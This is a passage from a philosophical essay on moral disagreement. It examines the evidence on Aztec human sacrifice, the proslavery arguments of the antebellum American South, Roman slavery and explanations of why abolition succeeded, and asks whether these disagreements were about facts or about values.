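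Estimates of the yearly total differ even more. Cortés wrote of three or four thousand victims a year. Others repeated a figure of 20,000, which may come from a letter by the first bishop of Mexico that Dodds Pennock could not trace. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a friar who defended the Indians against the conquerors, believed the number was never more than fifty. The conquerors had reason to exaggerate because the killings helped justify the conquest, and the Aztecs did too because large numbers made them look powerful.

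Some writers also counted victims only in Tenochtitlan, while others counted them across central Mexico. Modern estimates depend on the size of the population, which is uncertain. Cook estimated 15,000 victims a year when he thought central Mexico had 2 million inhabitants. He and Woodrow Borah later raised the population to 25 million, and Borah put the number of victims at 250,000. Dodds Pennock objects that there is no good reason to assume that sacrifices rose in proportion to population. She estimates that the regular festivals in Tenochtitlan took about 500 victims a year. Allowing for local temples and special occasions, she arrives at a total in the low thousands around the time of the Spanish invasion, and between 1,000 and 20,000 at the peak in the late fifteenth century.

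The city's great skull rack, on which priests displayed victims' heads, provides a partial check. Andrés de Tapia, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote that he and a companion counted its poles and calculated that it held 136,000 skulls. He also described two towers built of skulls and mortar. According to UNAM Global, scholars later wondered whether the rack had existed. Archaeologists from Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH) found part of it in 2015, under a building near the cathedral. The Past's *‘Tower of skulls’ discovered in Tenochtitlan* reports that one tower measured 4.7 metres across and dates from the reign of Ahuizotl, who ruled from 1486 to 1502. Hyperallergic's *119 Human Skulls Unearthed in 15th-century Aztec Shrine* adds that a further dig brought the total to more than 600 skulls, including those of women and children.

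Tapia was therefore right about the towers, but 600 skulls are too few to confirm a count of 136,000. One scholar calculated from the size of the temple precinct that the rack could have held at most 60,000 skulls. Nobody knows how many years it took to fill.

Some scholars still doubt that "human sacrifice" is the right name for what happened. *Deconstructing the Aztec human sacrifice* argues that colonial writers presented executions, funeral customs and ancestor worship as sacrifice, much as Europeans of the time accused innocent women of witchcraft. The skulls alone don't refute this argument. The journalist Lizzie Wade notes in *The human sacrifice problem* that they show the conquistadors didn't invent the skull rack, but not that the conquistadors understood its meaning. The *Florentine Codex* is stronger evidence against the argument, because in it Nahua elders describe the festivals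 in detail, including the killing of children who had committed no crime.

Uncertainty about the number of people sacrificed matters more for judging how violent the city was than for judging what its people approved of. Even 500 public killings a year, organised by priests and attended by crowds, would make sacrifice a central institution.

### The debt to the gods

In one Aztec myth, the god Quetzalcoatl brought bones from the land of the dead, and the gods bled on them to create the present human race. In another, the gods met in darkness at Teotihuacan, and one of them threw himself into a fire and became the sun. The sun did not move until the other gods had died as well. People therefore owed their lives to the gods' blood and had to give their own blood in return. This blood also fed the gods, who kept the sun moving and sent rain for the maize.

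The philosopher James Maffie argues in *Aztec Philosophy* (2014) that the Aztecs understood everything, including gods and people, as one sacred energy in constant motion, which they called *teotl*. On his reading, blood offerings returned energy to the process that sustains the world.

Someone with ordinary values who believed the sun would stop without human blood might well accept some killing, because refusing would doom everyone, including the person spared. In the trolley experiments, about half the participants approved of pushing one man to his death to save five.

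However, these beliefs do not determine who should die. If everyone owes the debt, a fair-minded believer might have drawn lots. The Mexica did share part of the burden, since ordinary men and women pierced their ears and tongues to give blood, and Mexica warriors risked being sacrificed by an enemy city. But they also bought slaves to sacrifice. The belief that one person may settle a debt with another person's life is a moral one, and it does not follow from any fact about the sun.

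The Aztecs also believed that victims went to a privileged afterlife, and Dodds Pennock compares the victims to Christian martyrs. If the belief was sincere, killing a captive did him less harm than it seems to us. But martyrs accept death for their own faith, while most captives had no choice. Some went up the steps shouting the praises of their cities, and others fainted and had to be dragged.

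The evidence that anyone consented to be sacrificed is mixed. Juan Bautista de Pomar, a descendant of the kings of the neighbouring city of Texcoco, wrote that no man chosen to represent Tezcatlipoca had ever been known to flee. Literary Hub tells the story of Shield Flower, a Mexica captive from the years before the empire, who painted herself for sacrifice and demanded that her captors proceed. Her people preserved the story and had reason to portray her as brave. Clendinnen finds no sign of volunteers. She explains the victims' cooperation by isolation, drink, possibly drugs, and repeated rehearsals, in which priests led captives to the stone and cut out a pretend heart made of maize.

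The families' behaviour also suggests that people did not see these deaths simply as good fortune. Parents wept for the children they gave to Tlaloc, and a captor's relatives wept at the thought that he might die as his captive had. Their tears show that the Mexica understood what they were taking from other people, but do not prove that they doubted the afterlife, since Christians who believe in heaven also weep at funerals.

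### What parents told their children

Outside war and ritual, the Aztecs treated killing as a serious crime. Sahagún's informants called murderers rash, brutal and disorderly. According to Durán, a murderer became the slave of the victim's widow or relatives and had to provide for the dead man's children. Adultery and theft could carry the death penalty.

The fullest record of everyday morality is Book 6 of the *Florentine Codex*, which contains speeches that parents made to children approaching adulthood. In the translation on Children and Youth in History, a father calls his son "my precious necklace" and "my precious feather" and warns him that life on earth is not assured. He tells him to get up at night to sweep and offer incense, and advises him to speak calmly, ignore gossip, dress plainly and eat slowly. Other speeches praise humility and hard work.

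Dodds Pennock (2011), in *Insights from the 'Ancient Word'*, discusses a mother's speech to her daughter. The mother recalls carrying and nursing her. She tells her daughter not to hurry, which looks reckless, or stroll, which looks pompous. She also tells her not to be a hypocrite or let hatred show in her face, but to show anger at the proper time so that nobody despises her. The mother compares life to walking along a mountain ridge with an abyss on either side.

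A proverb in the same book calls the earth slippery. People said it of someone who had lived well and then fallen into wrongdoing, as if he had slipped in mud. Maffie thinks the central question of Aztec philosophy was how to keep one's balance on this slippery earth. The philosopher Sebastian Purcell, in his essay *Life on the slippery Earth*, compares the Aztecs with Aristotle, since both recommended a middle course between extremes. But Purcell argues that the Aztecs aimed at a "rooted" life rather than a happy one, because happiness does not last. They also expected everyone to slip, so they relied less on perfecting an individual's character and more on support from family, elders and custom.

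Most of this advice would be familiar to parents in any of the countries that Schwartz and Bardi surveyed. An Aztec father who filled in their questionnaire might have rated conformity and tradition highly, as a conservative modern father would, but his answers would not have revealed the skull rack.

The speeches are imperfect evidence because they describe ideals and Sahagún's informants were mostly noblemen. Sahagún also thought the speeches useful for young Christians, and the historian Louise Burkhart has warned against treating them as word-for-word records from before the conquest. Dodds Pennock replies that the speeches, for example in their advice about anger, fit Spanish ideas of women's place too poorly for a Spaniard to have made them up. She also argues that commoners had many of the same duties as nobles, such as sweeping and keeping vigil.

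Even if the speeches are authentic, they do not show that ordinary Aztec morality was separate from sacrifice. The same moral education that taught children to be modest at table also taught them that feeding the sun with enemies' blood was a duty. In another speech in Book 6, a midwife tells a newborn boy that his real home is the battlefield and that his task is to give the sun food and drink.

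### Captor and captive

Clendinnen makes the strongest case that the Mexica were morally strange. She wanted to understand how ordinary people lived with the killing of captives, because they took part in much of what happened before and after. Neighbourhoods housed and fed the captives before they died. Afterwards, households cooked the captives' flesh and displayed the thighbones in the courtyard.

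Her most striking example is the Feast of the Flaying of Men. A warrior who had taken a notable captive visited him for weeks, adorned him and showed him off. On the day of the festival, the captive drank pulque, an alcoholic drink made from agave. Priests tied him by the waist to a round stone and gave him a club edged with feathers instead of blades. He fought up to four warriors armed with bladed weapons, who tried to cut him lightly and make the fight last. When he fell, a priest cut out his heart.

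The captor carried a bowl of the captive's blood round the city and put some on the mouths of the idols. He had called the captive his beloved son, and the captive had called him his beloved father. The captor's relatives ate maize stew with a piece of the dead man's flesh, but he refused it, asking, "Shall I perchance eat my very self?" He wore the chalk and feathers of a victim at this meal, and later he put on the dead man's skin.

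Clendinnen warns against reading tenderness into the words "father" and "son". On her account, the captor identified closely with his captive, seeing in him the death he might die himself, and wanted him to die well. She finds no sign that the captor or his family pitied the man. Many moral traditions, by contrast, assume that people who see themselves in a victim will want to spare him. This difference is harder to explain by a false belief about the sun.

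She also describes an unfamiliar view of authority. Tezcatlipoca, the god most closely connected with the Mexica ruler, mocked people and ruined them for amusement. The Mexica said that a newly chosen ruler was already "our lord, our executioner, and our enemy". They urged him to be kind, but they did not assume that rulers or gods were on their side.

This interpretation is weakest where it infers what people felt. The elders described public ceremonies, decades after the last one, to students working for a friar. A captor who felt pity might have hidden it, and the elders might not have mentioned it. The crowd's tears for Tlaloc's children also show that the Mexica could pity a victim and still want the ceremony to continue. Schwitzgebel's distrust of reports of alien moralities applies here, though not to the killings, which left physical remains.

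Isaac (2005), in *Aztec Cannibalism*, finds that in the major histories Nahua authors wrote after the conquest, cannibalism appears almost only in three stories in which somebody tricks an enemy into eating human flesh, and the victims are horrified. Aztecs may have found cannibalism disgusting outside a sacred setting, or the authors, writing in a Christian colony, may have been ashamed of the custom and left it out.

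Europeans of the time also killed people in public for religious reasons. Dodds Pennock points out that the Spanish Inquisition burned heretics whom it expected to go to hell, while the Aztecs honoured their victims. Montaigne made a similar comparison in the sixteenth century, and thought it more barbarous to torture a living man in the name of religion than to eat a dead one. Clendinnen sees an important difference, because Europeans could tell themselves that the condemned were guilty, while Mexica victims had done nothing wrong and nobody needed to think they had. This makes the killings harder for modern readers to accept, but it also meant the Mexica had no need to despise the people they killed.

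### Sacrifice and political power

Many scholars have tried to explain human sacrifice by reasons the Aztecs did not give. Cook thought it kept the population down, and Michael Harner and Marvin Harris thought it supplied meat to people who had little animal protein. Dodds Pennock finds it somewhat offensive to dismiss what people said about their own motives.

The political explanation is more plausible. Mexica rulers invited allied and enemy lords to watch the great ceremonies. The archaeologist Eduardo Matos called the skull rack "a show of might" in CBS News' *Mexico finds skull trophy rack at Aztec temple complex*. Frances Berdan, quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Researcher’s book on Aztecs focuses not on rulers but on average citizens*, also thinks some kings held mass sacrifices partly to intimidate people. Clendinnen accepts this description of the state ceremonies but thinks it leaves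 out what they meant to participants.

Joseph Watts and colleagues tested a general version of the idea in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016). They used records of 93 traditional Austronesian cultures, which spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar, New Zealand and Easter Island. The Aztecs were not among them. Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order* reports that sacrifice occurred in 25% of cultures with little or no social hierarchy, 37% of moderately stratified ones and 67% of highly stratified ones.

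These percentages alone do not show whether sacrifice strengthened hierarchy or hierarchy encouraged sacrifice. They could also mislead because related cultures may have inherited both from the same ancestors. Watts explains in R&D World that his team accounted for common ancestry with phylogenetic methods, which model how traits change along the branches of a family tree. The researchers could then estimate whether cultures with sacrifice gained or lost hierarchy at different rates from those without it. They concluded that sacrifice made stratified societies less likely to become equal again and more likely to develop strict inherited classes.

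The anthropologist Michael Winkelman suspects that the study measured socially approved killing in general, because some of the sacrifices punished people for breaking taboos. If so, the result may apply as much to executions as to offerings to gods. The family tree also gives only an estimate of past changes, since nobody recorded most of them.

The result can't be applied directly to the Aztecs. In the Austronesian cultures, the victims were often people who had lost favour with the elite, so anyone of low rank had a reason to obey. Most adult victims in Tenochtitlan were probably foreigners, so the sacrifices may have been meant more as a warning to other cities than to the Mexica poor. They did not stop many subject peoples from joining Cortés, though these peoples may not have opposed sacrifice itself, since cities throughout the valley practised it.

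The political explanation is compatible with sincere belief, since priests and rulers may have gained from the idea of a debt to the gods while fully believing in it. Dodds Pennock (2022) argues in *A warlike culture?* that Aztec religion is almost impossible to separate from everyday activities. But if the ceremonies helped rulers stay in power, the rulers had a reason not to question the belief, which makes it a less innocent mistake.

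### Whether any Aztecs objected

The most famous Aztec opponent of human sacrifice is Nezahualcoyotl, the fifteenth-century poet and king of Texcoco. According to his descendant Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, he came to believe in one unseen creator and built a temple without idols. He supposedly could not abolish the sacrifices but persuaded the priests to kill only slaves and captives.

The story is probably untrue. Ixtlilxochitl wrote in the early seventeenth century, about 150 years after the king's death, and as a Christian he had good reason to want an ancestor who had almost discovered the true God. He also claimed that the Aztecs killed one in five of their subjects' children every year, which no society could have survived for long. Jongsoo Lee argues in *The Allure of Nezahualcoyotl* (2008) that colonial writers created the image of a peaceful king who rejected sacrifice, and that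 Texcoco under his rule worshipped and sacrificed much as Tenochtitlan did. Even if the story were true, a king who allowed the killing of captives and slaves would have left most of the practice in place.

There is no Aztec equivalent of Alcidamas, who said that nature had made nobody a slave, or of Plutarch, who called the killing of helots abominable. This may simply reflect which records survived. No Nahua books from before the conquest remain. The Spaniards destroyed many of them, and in the fifteenth century the Mexica ruler Itzcoatl had burned histories that did not suit him. Dissenters would also have had little chance to leave a record in a city where the state and the priests controlled education.

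On the other hand, people in a Christian colony had an incentive to say that their parents or grandparents had hated the sacrifices. If many had said so, the friars would probably have been glad to write it down. Clendinnen writes instead that old men were still ready to describe the festivals in lingering detail thirty or forty years after the conquest. This is some evidence that open opposition was rare among the men who became informants, but it isn't evidence of what the slaves thought, or the mothers whose children the priests had bought.

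## Slavery in the United States before the Civil War

The American South left a much fuller record of its moral opinions than Sparta or Tenochtitlan. Slaveholders defended slavery in speeches, sermons and books, and people who had escaped it also wrote books.

The census of 1860 counted 3,953,696 enslaved people in the slave states, according to a table from the University of Maryland. They made up 32% of the population there, and 39% in the eleven states that formed the Confederacy. They were the majority in South Carolina and Mississippi. Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery* puts the South's enslaved population at about 654,000 in 1790, so that population grew sixfold by 1860.

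*1860 Census Population* divides the number of slaveholders in each state by the number of free families, nearly all of them white. The result is 37% in Georgia, 35% in Alabama, 20% in Arkansas and 3% in Delaware. For the Confederate states together it is about 31%, so most white southern families owned no slaves. These figures only roughly measure the share of families that held slaves, because a husband and wife who each owned slaves count twice, and families who hired slaves from a neighbour are not counted as slaveholders.

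### The arguments for slavery

Before the 1830s, southern politicians often called slavery a necessary evil. They later defended it as good in itself, as PBS's *James Henry Hammond advocates slavery* notes. Their arguments mixed factual claims with moral ones, and we need to separate the two to see where the defenders disagreed with their opponents.

Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist pastor in Virginia, defined slavery in *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841) as holding a human being as property without that person's consent. He used the Bible to argue that God had approved of slavery in the time of Abraham and written it into the law of Israel, that Jesus had recognised it, and that it was "full of mercy". He cited Noah's curse that Canaan, whose descendants Stringfellow took to be Africans, would be a servant to his brothers. He also noted that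 Abraham, whom God favoured, had enough slaves to arm 318 of them. When Hagar, a slave, ran away from Abraham's wife, who had treated her harshly, an angel told her to go back and submit. Stringfellow remarked that if God had wanted to teach the world to abhor slavery, this was a bad way to do it.

Stringfellow was largely right about what the Bible says about Abraham, which is a factual matter. His claim about the ancestry of Africans is also factual, but it has no basis, and the story of Noah's curse does not mention skin colour. His moral premise is that nothing is a sin unless Scripture shows it to be one. Virginians did not apply this premise consistently. Stringfellow says that wives were property in Jacob's time and that Jacob bought two with fourteen years' work, but Stringfellow's neighbours did not conclude that a man could buy two wives.

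Alexander Stephens, vice president of the Confederacy, defended slavery on racial grounds in his *Corner Stone Speech* of March 1861, which survives only in a newspaper reporter's summary. He said that the new government rested on the "great truth" that black people were not the equals of white people and that slavery was their natural condition. He admitted that Jefferson and most leading statesmen of Jefferson's time had thought slavery wrong in principle, but said they had mistakenly assumed that the races were equal. He granted that if the abolitionists had been right about equality, their conclusions would have been "logical and just".

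On this account the dispute was entirely about a fact, which Stephens got wrong. But his argument also depends on the moral premise that people of lesser ability may be owned. Others shared many of his beliefs about race but rejected that premise. Jefferson suspected that black people were inferior in reason, yet he wrote to the French bishop Henri Grégoire in 1809 that their degree of talent "is no measure of their rights". He reasoned that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone else. Abraham Lincoln denied in 1858 that he wanted social and political equality between the races, but held that a black man had as much right as anyone to eat the bread his own hands had earned.

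Stephens did not apply the premise that low ability justified slavery to white people either. It would have justified enslaving the least able white Georgians, but he said that all white people, rich or poor, were equal before the law, and that governments which had made serfs of their own race had violated nature. In practice, legal protection depended on race, and defenders of slavery used claims about ability to justify the distinction.

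John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, argued in an 1837 speech, which Teaching American History prints as *Slavery a Positive Good*, that in every wealthy society one part of the community had lived on the labour of another. He thought the South did this more openly and more kindly. He asked his listeners to compare an old slave, surrounded by family and under a master's care, with a pauper in a European poorhouse. He also argued that slavery spared the South the conflict between labour and capital that troubled other rich societies.

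In *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, an 1858 Senate speech, James Henry Hammond said that every society needs a class "to perform the drudgery of life", as a house needs a mudsill, its lowest beam. Without this class, he argued, no other could lead progress and civilisation. He said the South had found what he called an inferior race for the purpose, whereas the North used white people who were their employers' equals and resented their position. Unpleasant work has to be done, but this does not require slavery. Hammond answered that northern labourers were already "essentially slaves", hired by the day instead of for life. But a northern labourer could leave his employer, and the employer could not sell his children. Hammond ignored these differences, which mattered most to many slaves.

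George Fitzhugh, in *Cannibals All!* (1857), took this attack on free labour furthest. He called everybody who lived on other people's work a cannibal, and thought northern capitalists were the worst because they used up their workers without having to feed them in old age. He believed that nineteen people out of twenty had a natural right to a master. He argued that society has a duty to protect the weak, that nobody can protect people without power to control them, and that society therefore has a duty to enslave the weak.

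Almost everyone accepts the first step, and the second is partly true of children. The conclusion follows only if slavery is the same as guardianship, which Fitzhugh asserts by calling parents and teachers masters under another name. He also saw that the Bible's slaves were not a separate race, so anyone who defended black slavery from Scripture while calling white slavery wrong had given up Scripture's authority. Other defenders avoided this problem, but Fitzhugh responded by defending slavery in general. He still thought that white Americans should stay free while land was plentiful, and that nearly all black people needed masters but only the weaker white people did.

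His complaints about industrial England were based on real conditions. He quoted an official inquiry into young dressmakers who hid their illnesses for fear that their employers would turn them out. But his claim that southern slaves were the happiest people in the world was far from true. Historians estimate that an enslaved baby could expect to live 21 or 22 years, compared with 40 to 43 for a white baby. Thousands of slaves also ran away to become free workers, and hardly any free workers asked to be enslaved.

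### Opponents inside the society

Former slaves contradicted Hammond's description of slaves as contented and without aspirations. David Walker, a free black man from North Carolina who sold used clothes in Boston, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* in 1829. He answered Jefferson's remarks about black inferiority, urged slaves to resist, and asked white Americans to compare their Declaration of Independence with their conduct.

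Harriet Jacobs hid for almost seven years in a crawlspace above her grandmother's storeroom to escape a master who pursued her sexually. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), she remembers an earlier mistress who was kind to her, taught her to read, and taught her to love her neighbour as herself. The mistress left Jacobs to a five-year-old niece in her will. "I suppose she did not recognize me as her neighbor," Jacobs writes. By this account, both women accepted the same biblical rule but differed over whether it covered Jacobs.

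Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838, and Harriet Jacobs could write, unlike most slaves, and abolitionists helped publish their books. Other slaves may have accepted more of what their masters taught them. The philosopher Paul Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* (2001) cites a former slave who hoped to go to heaven with her white folks and wait on them there. She may have meant it, or she may have been telling a white listener what he wanted to hear. Slaves' actions are less ambiguous than such statements. Some ran away, and others rebelled even though they would almost certainly die for it. In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher in Virginia, led a revolt that killed about 55 white people.

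White southerners disagreed among themselves as well. Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just. In 1820 he compared slavery to a wolf that Americans had by the ear and could neither hold nor safely let go, with justice on one side and self-preservation on the other. He enslaved more than 600 people during his life and freed very few of them, so he sacrificed little for these views. But he plainly recognized, from within his own society and time, that slavery was unjust.

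After Turner's revolt, Virginia's House of Delegates debated whether to end slavery, and a motion in favour of acting lost by 73 votes to 58. Many of those who wanted abolition also wanted to send the freed people out of the state. Hinton Rowan Helper of North Carolina, who intensely disliked black people, attacked slavery in 1857 because it kept white people who owned no slaves poor. The sisters Sarah and Angelina Grimké, daughters of a South Carolina slaveholder, thought slavery was a sin and moved north to campaign against it. These people all wanted slavery to end, but for very different reasons, which would not have shown up in a survey limited to whether it should end.

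### What southerners could read and say

Such debates became rarer in the South after 1832, partly because southern states made them dangerous. Copies of Walker's *Appeal* reached southern ports in 1829, some carried by sailors. Georgia responded within weeks by making it a capital crime to circulate writing that might incite slaves to revolt, and by banning teaching slaves to read. Several other states passed or tightened laws against teaching slaves in the next few years.

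In 1835 the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison and his allies mailed their literature to southerners. The postmaster general suggested that postmasters not deliver it, and President Andrew Jackson, a slaveholder himself, agreed, according to Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*. The abolitionists turned to petitions instead. An introduction to Calhoun's *Speech on Reception of Abolition Petitions* reports that in 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a "gag rule" that set these aside without discussion. Calhoun wanted the Senate to refuse them too. When colleagues proposed to defeat abolition by reasoning against it, he answered that even "the most unquestionable right may be rendered doubtful" once people are free to dispute it.

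Abolitionists could be more open to opposing arguments than slavery's defenders could. An abolitionist who lectured in Charleston would have risked a mob. Documenting the American South recounts that Fitzhugh lectured in New Haven and debated abolitionists there and in Boston in 1855, and that he went home unconvinced. Garrison's newspaper reprinted parts of Hammond's speech a month after he gave it, according to The Liberator Files' *Slavery Makes the South Strong (the Mud-Sill Speech)*.

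These bans make it harder to say what "the South" valued. Enslaved people, who made up most of South Carolina's population, could not vote, publish or testify against white people in court. White critics of slavery had good reason to keep quiet or leave. The books and speeches of the 1850s therefore exaggerate how far southerners agreed. Still, the bans had some public support. In July 1835 a crowd in Charleston broke into the post office to take the abolitionists' mail and burned it the next night. Slavery itself had wide support among white southerners, including those who owned no slaves. It is fair to call this support a value of the white South, but calling it a value of the South as a whole counts only the opinions of people whom the law already protected.

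The laws against teaching enslaved people to read were also hard to reconcile with the theory that black people were inferior. Douglass argued in his 1852 speech about the Fourth of July that nobody passes such laws about cattle, which cannot learn to read. He added that Virginia punished a black man with death for seventy-two crimes, only two of which carried the same penalty for a white man. A state that holds people responsible for crimes already treats them as moral beings who can understand a law and choose to break it.

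### Choosing not to know

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks that people who defend slavery are usually guilty of affected ignorance, choosing not to know what one can and should know. Her everyday examples include the head of an investment bank who refuses to hear how it makes its profits, and a mother who never asks how her son pays for the expensive presents he gives her. In a 1994 paper and in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she rejects the common view that a culture can make its members unable to see that a practice is wrong.

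She first argues that people's ignorance of something does not prove they could not have known it, especially when they profit from the ignorance. She adds that anyone who has learned a language can deny a statement as well as assert it. People who can say that there are slaves can also say that there are none, and can therefore imagine a society without them. Finally, she argues that a culture continues only because individuals choose to carry it on, and that they are answerable for what they choose.

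Much of the debate about this view concerns ancient Greece, but the American South fits it better. Southern politicians had heard the case against slavery many times, and Stephens could summarise it accurately. Calhoun opposed even discussing it. In his *Narrative* (1845), Douglass recalls that Hugh Auld, his master in Baltimore, stopped his wife Sophia from teaching him to read because it would "forever unfit him to be a slave". Auld understood what an educated slave would conclude. He may still have sincerely believed that conclusion false and only feared its effects. But someone confident that slaves were content and incapable of learning would have had little reason to forbid the lessons.

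Benson agrees that people choose ignorance more often than we admit, but he thinks culture sometimes excuses them. He points out that Aristotle had every incentive to leave slavery unexamined, yet he examined it, considered objections, and concluded that some people were slaves by nature. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle could not see the truth as that he refused to. Oppression also makes the evidence against it harder to see. A Greek aristocrat, for example, never worked beside slaves, so he saw little of what they could do. Being able to say "there are no slaves" is not much help to someone who cannot picture how people would get food and clothes without them.

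Benson's strongest example is a slave whose upbringing has taught him to think of himself as another man's equipment. Such a man might accept slavery, and it would be unfair to blame him for failing to question it. The example supports Benson's claim, which is only that culture can limit what some people can see without limiting everyone equally.

The South offers evidence for both views. White southerners kept slaves from learning and then took their lack of learning as a sign of low intelligence, so a white child who grew up there in the 1850s saw what looked like proof of it every day. On the other hand, Sophia Auld saw the truth easily and then learned not to see it. Douglass writes that she had never owned a slave before he arrived, and that at first she treated him as she supposed one human being ought to treat another. After her husband warned her, she became even harsher than he was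 about Douglass's reading, and would snatch a newspaper out of Douglass's hands.

Other philosophers blame the ignorant on different grounds. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* argues that ignorance which grows out of a vice is blameworthy no matter how many people share it. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, argues that people are responsible for such wrongs because they belong to the group that commits them, whether or not they chose to be ignorant. These arguments about blame don't settle how far slaveholders' values differed from those of their critics, because a person can be entirely to blame for a value he really holds.

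### Roman slaveholders

Roman slavery suggests that slavery did not always depend on a false theory of inferiority, and that people could defend it without one, despite what Stephens's concession might seem to imply. Romans enslaved defeated enemies of many nations, foundlings, and the children of enslaved women. When a citizen formally freed a slave, the freed person normally became a citizen too. Many former slaves bought slaves of their own, though they could hardly have believed that slaves were a lower kind of being or been ignorant of how it felt to be enslaved.

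Roman lawyers did not justify slavery by claiming that slaves were inferior either. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution of the law common to all peoples, by which one person comes to be owned by another "contrary to nature". Ulpian wrote that all people are equal under natural law. Both statements appear in the *Digest*, a collection of Roman law, alongside detailed rules for buying and selling slaves. The philosopher Seneca reminded a friend that his slaves breathed the same air as he did and would die as he would. He advised the friend to treat them as he would want a superior to treat him, but did not tell him to free them.

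The historian Tacitus describes how a slave murdered Rome's city prefect, Pedanius Secundus, in AD 61. By custom, every slave in the house had to die, and there were about 400. A crowd gathered to save them because so many were innocent. In the Senate, Gaius Cassius admitted that every large exemplary punishment involves some injustice to individuals, but he argued that the public benefit made up for it and that only fear would keep slaves in check. The Senate agreed, and Nero lined the road with soldiers so that the executions could go ahead. Cassius's argument depends only on the judgment that masters' safety matters more than 400 lives, not on a theory that slaves deserve less by nature.

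Romans sometimes spoke of foreigners with contempt. Cicero called Jews and Syrians peoples born to be slaves, and Cassius complained of households full of foreigners with strange religions or none. But Roman slavery did not rest on theories of inferiority, since a freed slave could become a citizen and own slaves. Douglass said in his 1852 speech that there was no man who "does not know that slavery is wrong for him". Romans surely knew that slavery would be terrible for them, but most treated it as a misfortune, like losing a war, and did not infer that they should spare others.

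A weaker version of the theory may still hold. Benson reports the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that most Greeks considered slavery neither just nor unjust. They recognised that it was arbitrary and rested on force, but they believed no society could survive without it. If Romans thought the same, their acceptance of slavery too depended on a false belief, but one about economics rather than about slaves. We can't tell from the Roman evidence whether a Roman who learned that rich societies can do without slaves would have freed his own or kept them for convenience.

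The comparison also suggests why Americans needed the racial theory more than Romans did. The historian Barbara Fields argued in 1990 that racial ideology explained slavery to people whose republic rested on liberty and natural rights. Romans had never declared that all men had a right to liberty, so they had less to explain. Stephens's account fits this, since he said that many southerners had still rejected his "great truth" twenty years earlier, when southerners had already owned slaves for two centuries.

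### Why abolition won

Slavery had existed for thousands of years before any large movement tried to end it everywhere. Individuals had condemned it, including Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who asked what price anyone could put on the image of God. Most research on why a movement succeeded concerns Britain, where Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the colonies in 1833.

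The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation for British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that the sugar colonies were in decline and that British industry no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still growing and profitable when Parliament ended it. Britain also paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation in the 1830s, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, which is hard to explain by a profit motive.

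Fitzhugh attributed views on the slave trade to economic interest. He wrote that by the time of the American Revolution, planters had more slaves than they could use and so turned against the trade, while the ports that profited from it defended it. This is partly plausible, because a planter with slaves to sell gains when imports stop. But the same planter would lose the slaves' entire value if slavery itself ended. Slavery was not dying out on its own in 1860. Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* notes that it was profitable and that much of the profit came from the rising price of slaves.

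Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that moral disapproval cannot fully explain the British campaign against the slave trade, because many people in Britain disliked slavery long before the 1780s and did nothing about it. Brown argues that the American Revolution turned this feeling into a campaign. During the conflict, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty. In his account, the campaigners were sincere, but after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade also became a way to show their own and their nation's virtue. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, West Indian and American slaveholders could have resisted together, and the campaign might have failed or never begun.

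The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also doubts that argument alone could have changed the minds of slavery's defenders. In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, she argues that power distorts moral reasoning, because powerful people easily find principles that suit them. Hammond and Calhoun fit this description. She thinks such people change their minds in response to contention, meaning petitions, boycotts, court cases and revolts that force them to answer to those they have ignored. People also learn by trying the alternative. After emancipation, Britain could see what free labour in the Caribbean was like.

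People drew different lessons from emancipation in Jamaica. Many freed people left the plantations to farm their own land, and sugar production fell. The proslavery writer George Fitzhugh quoted a London newspaper that called the result a relapse into savagery. He argued that the reformers had expected freed people to work harder for less, and had made the mistake of setting them "really free". Someone who cared about the freed people's own wishes would have seen the same result as a success. Experience could correct factual beliefs, such as the belief that freed slaves would starve or massacre their masters, but observers still had to decide whose interests counted.

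In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown and gives a small number of Quakers much of the credit for abolition. One of them, Benjamin Lay, stabbed a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice at a Quaker meeting in 1738, spattering the slaveholders there. MacAskill thinks abolition was far from inevitable, and that there was a real possibility of a rich industrial world with legal slavery. This can't be tested directly, but industrialization did not always end slavery, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour on an enormous scale.

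The Civil War ended slavery in the United States, though most northerners did not at first fight for that purpose. Lincoln wrote in August 1862 that if he could save the Union without freeing any slave, he would. By then slaves were leaving plantations for the Union army's lines in large numbers, and about 180,000 black men eventually served in that army. Moral argument still mattered, because southern states seceded after northern voters had elected a president who called slavery wrong and opposed its spread. If moral argument was the main cause of abolition, that suggests slaveholding societies already had values that could condemn slavery. If abolition depended more on Britain's loss of its American colonies in 1783 and the Union's victory in 1865, then today's agreement that slavery is wrong is weaker evidence that people anywhere would reach that conclusion by reasoning. Britain used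 its navy and treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade, and Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, did so only in 1981.

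## Whether the disagreements are about facts or about values

Alexander Stephens granted that the abolitionists' conclusions would have followed if black and white people had been equal. If he meant it, he and the abolitionists disagreed about a fact and shared the relevant values. Moral realists, who believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers, hope that most moral disagreements are like this.

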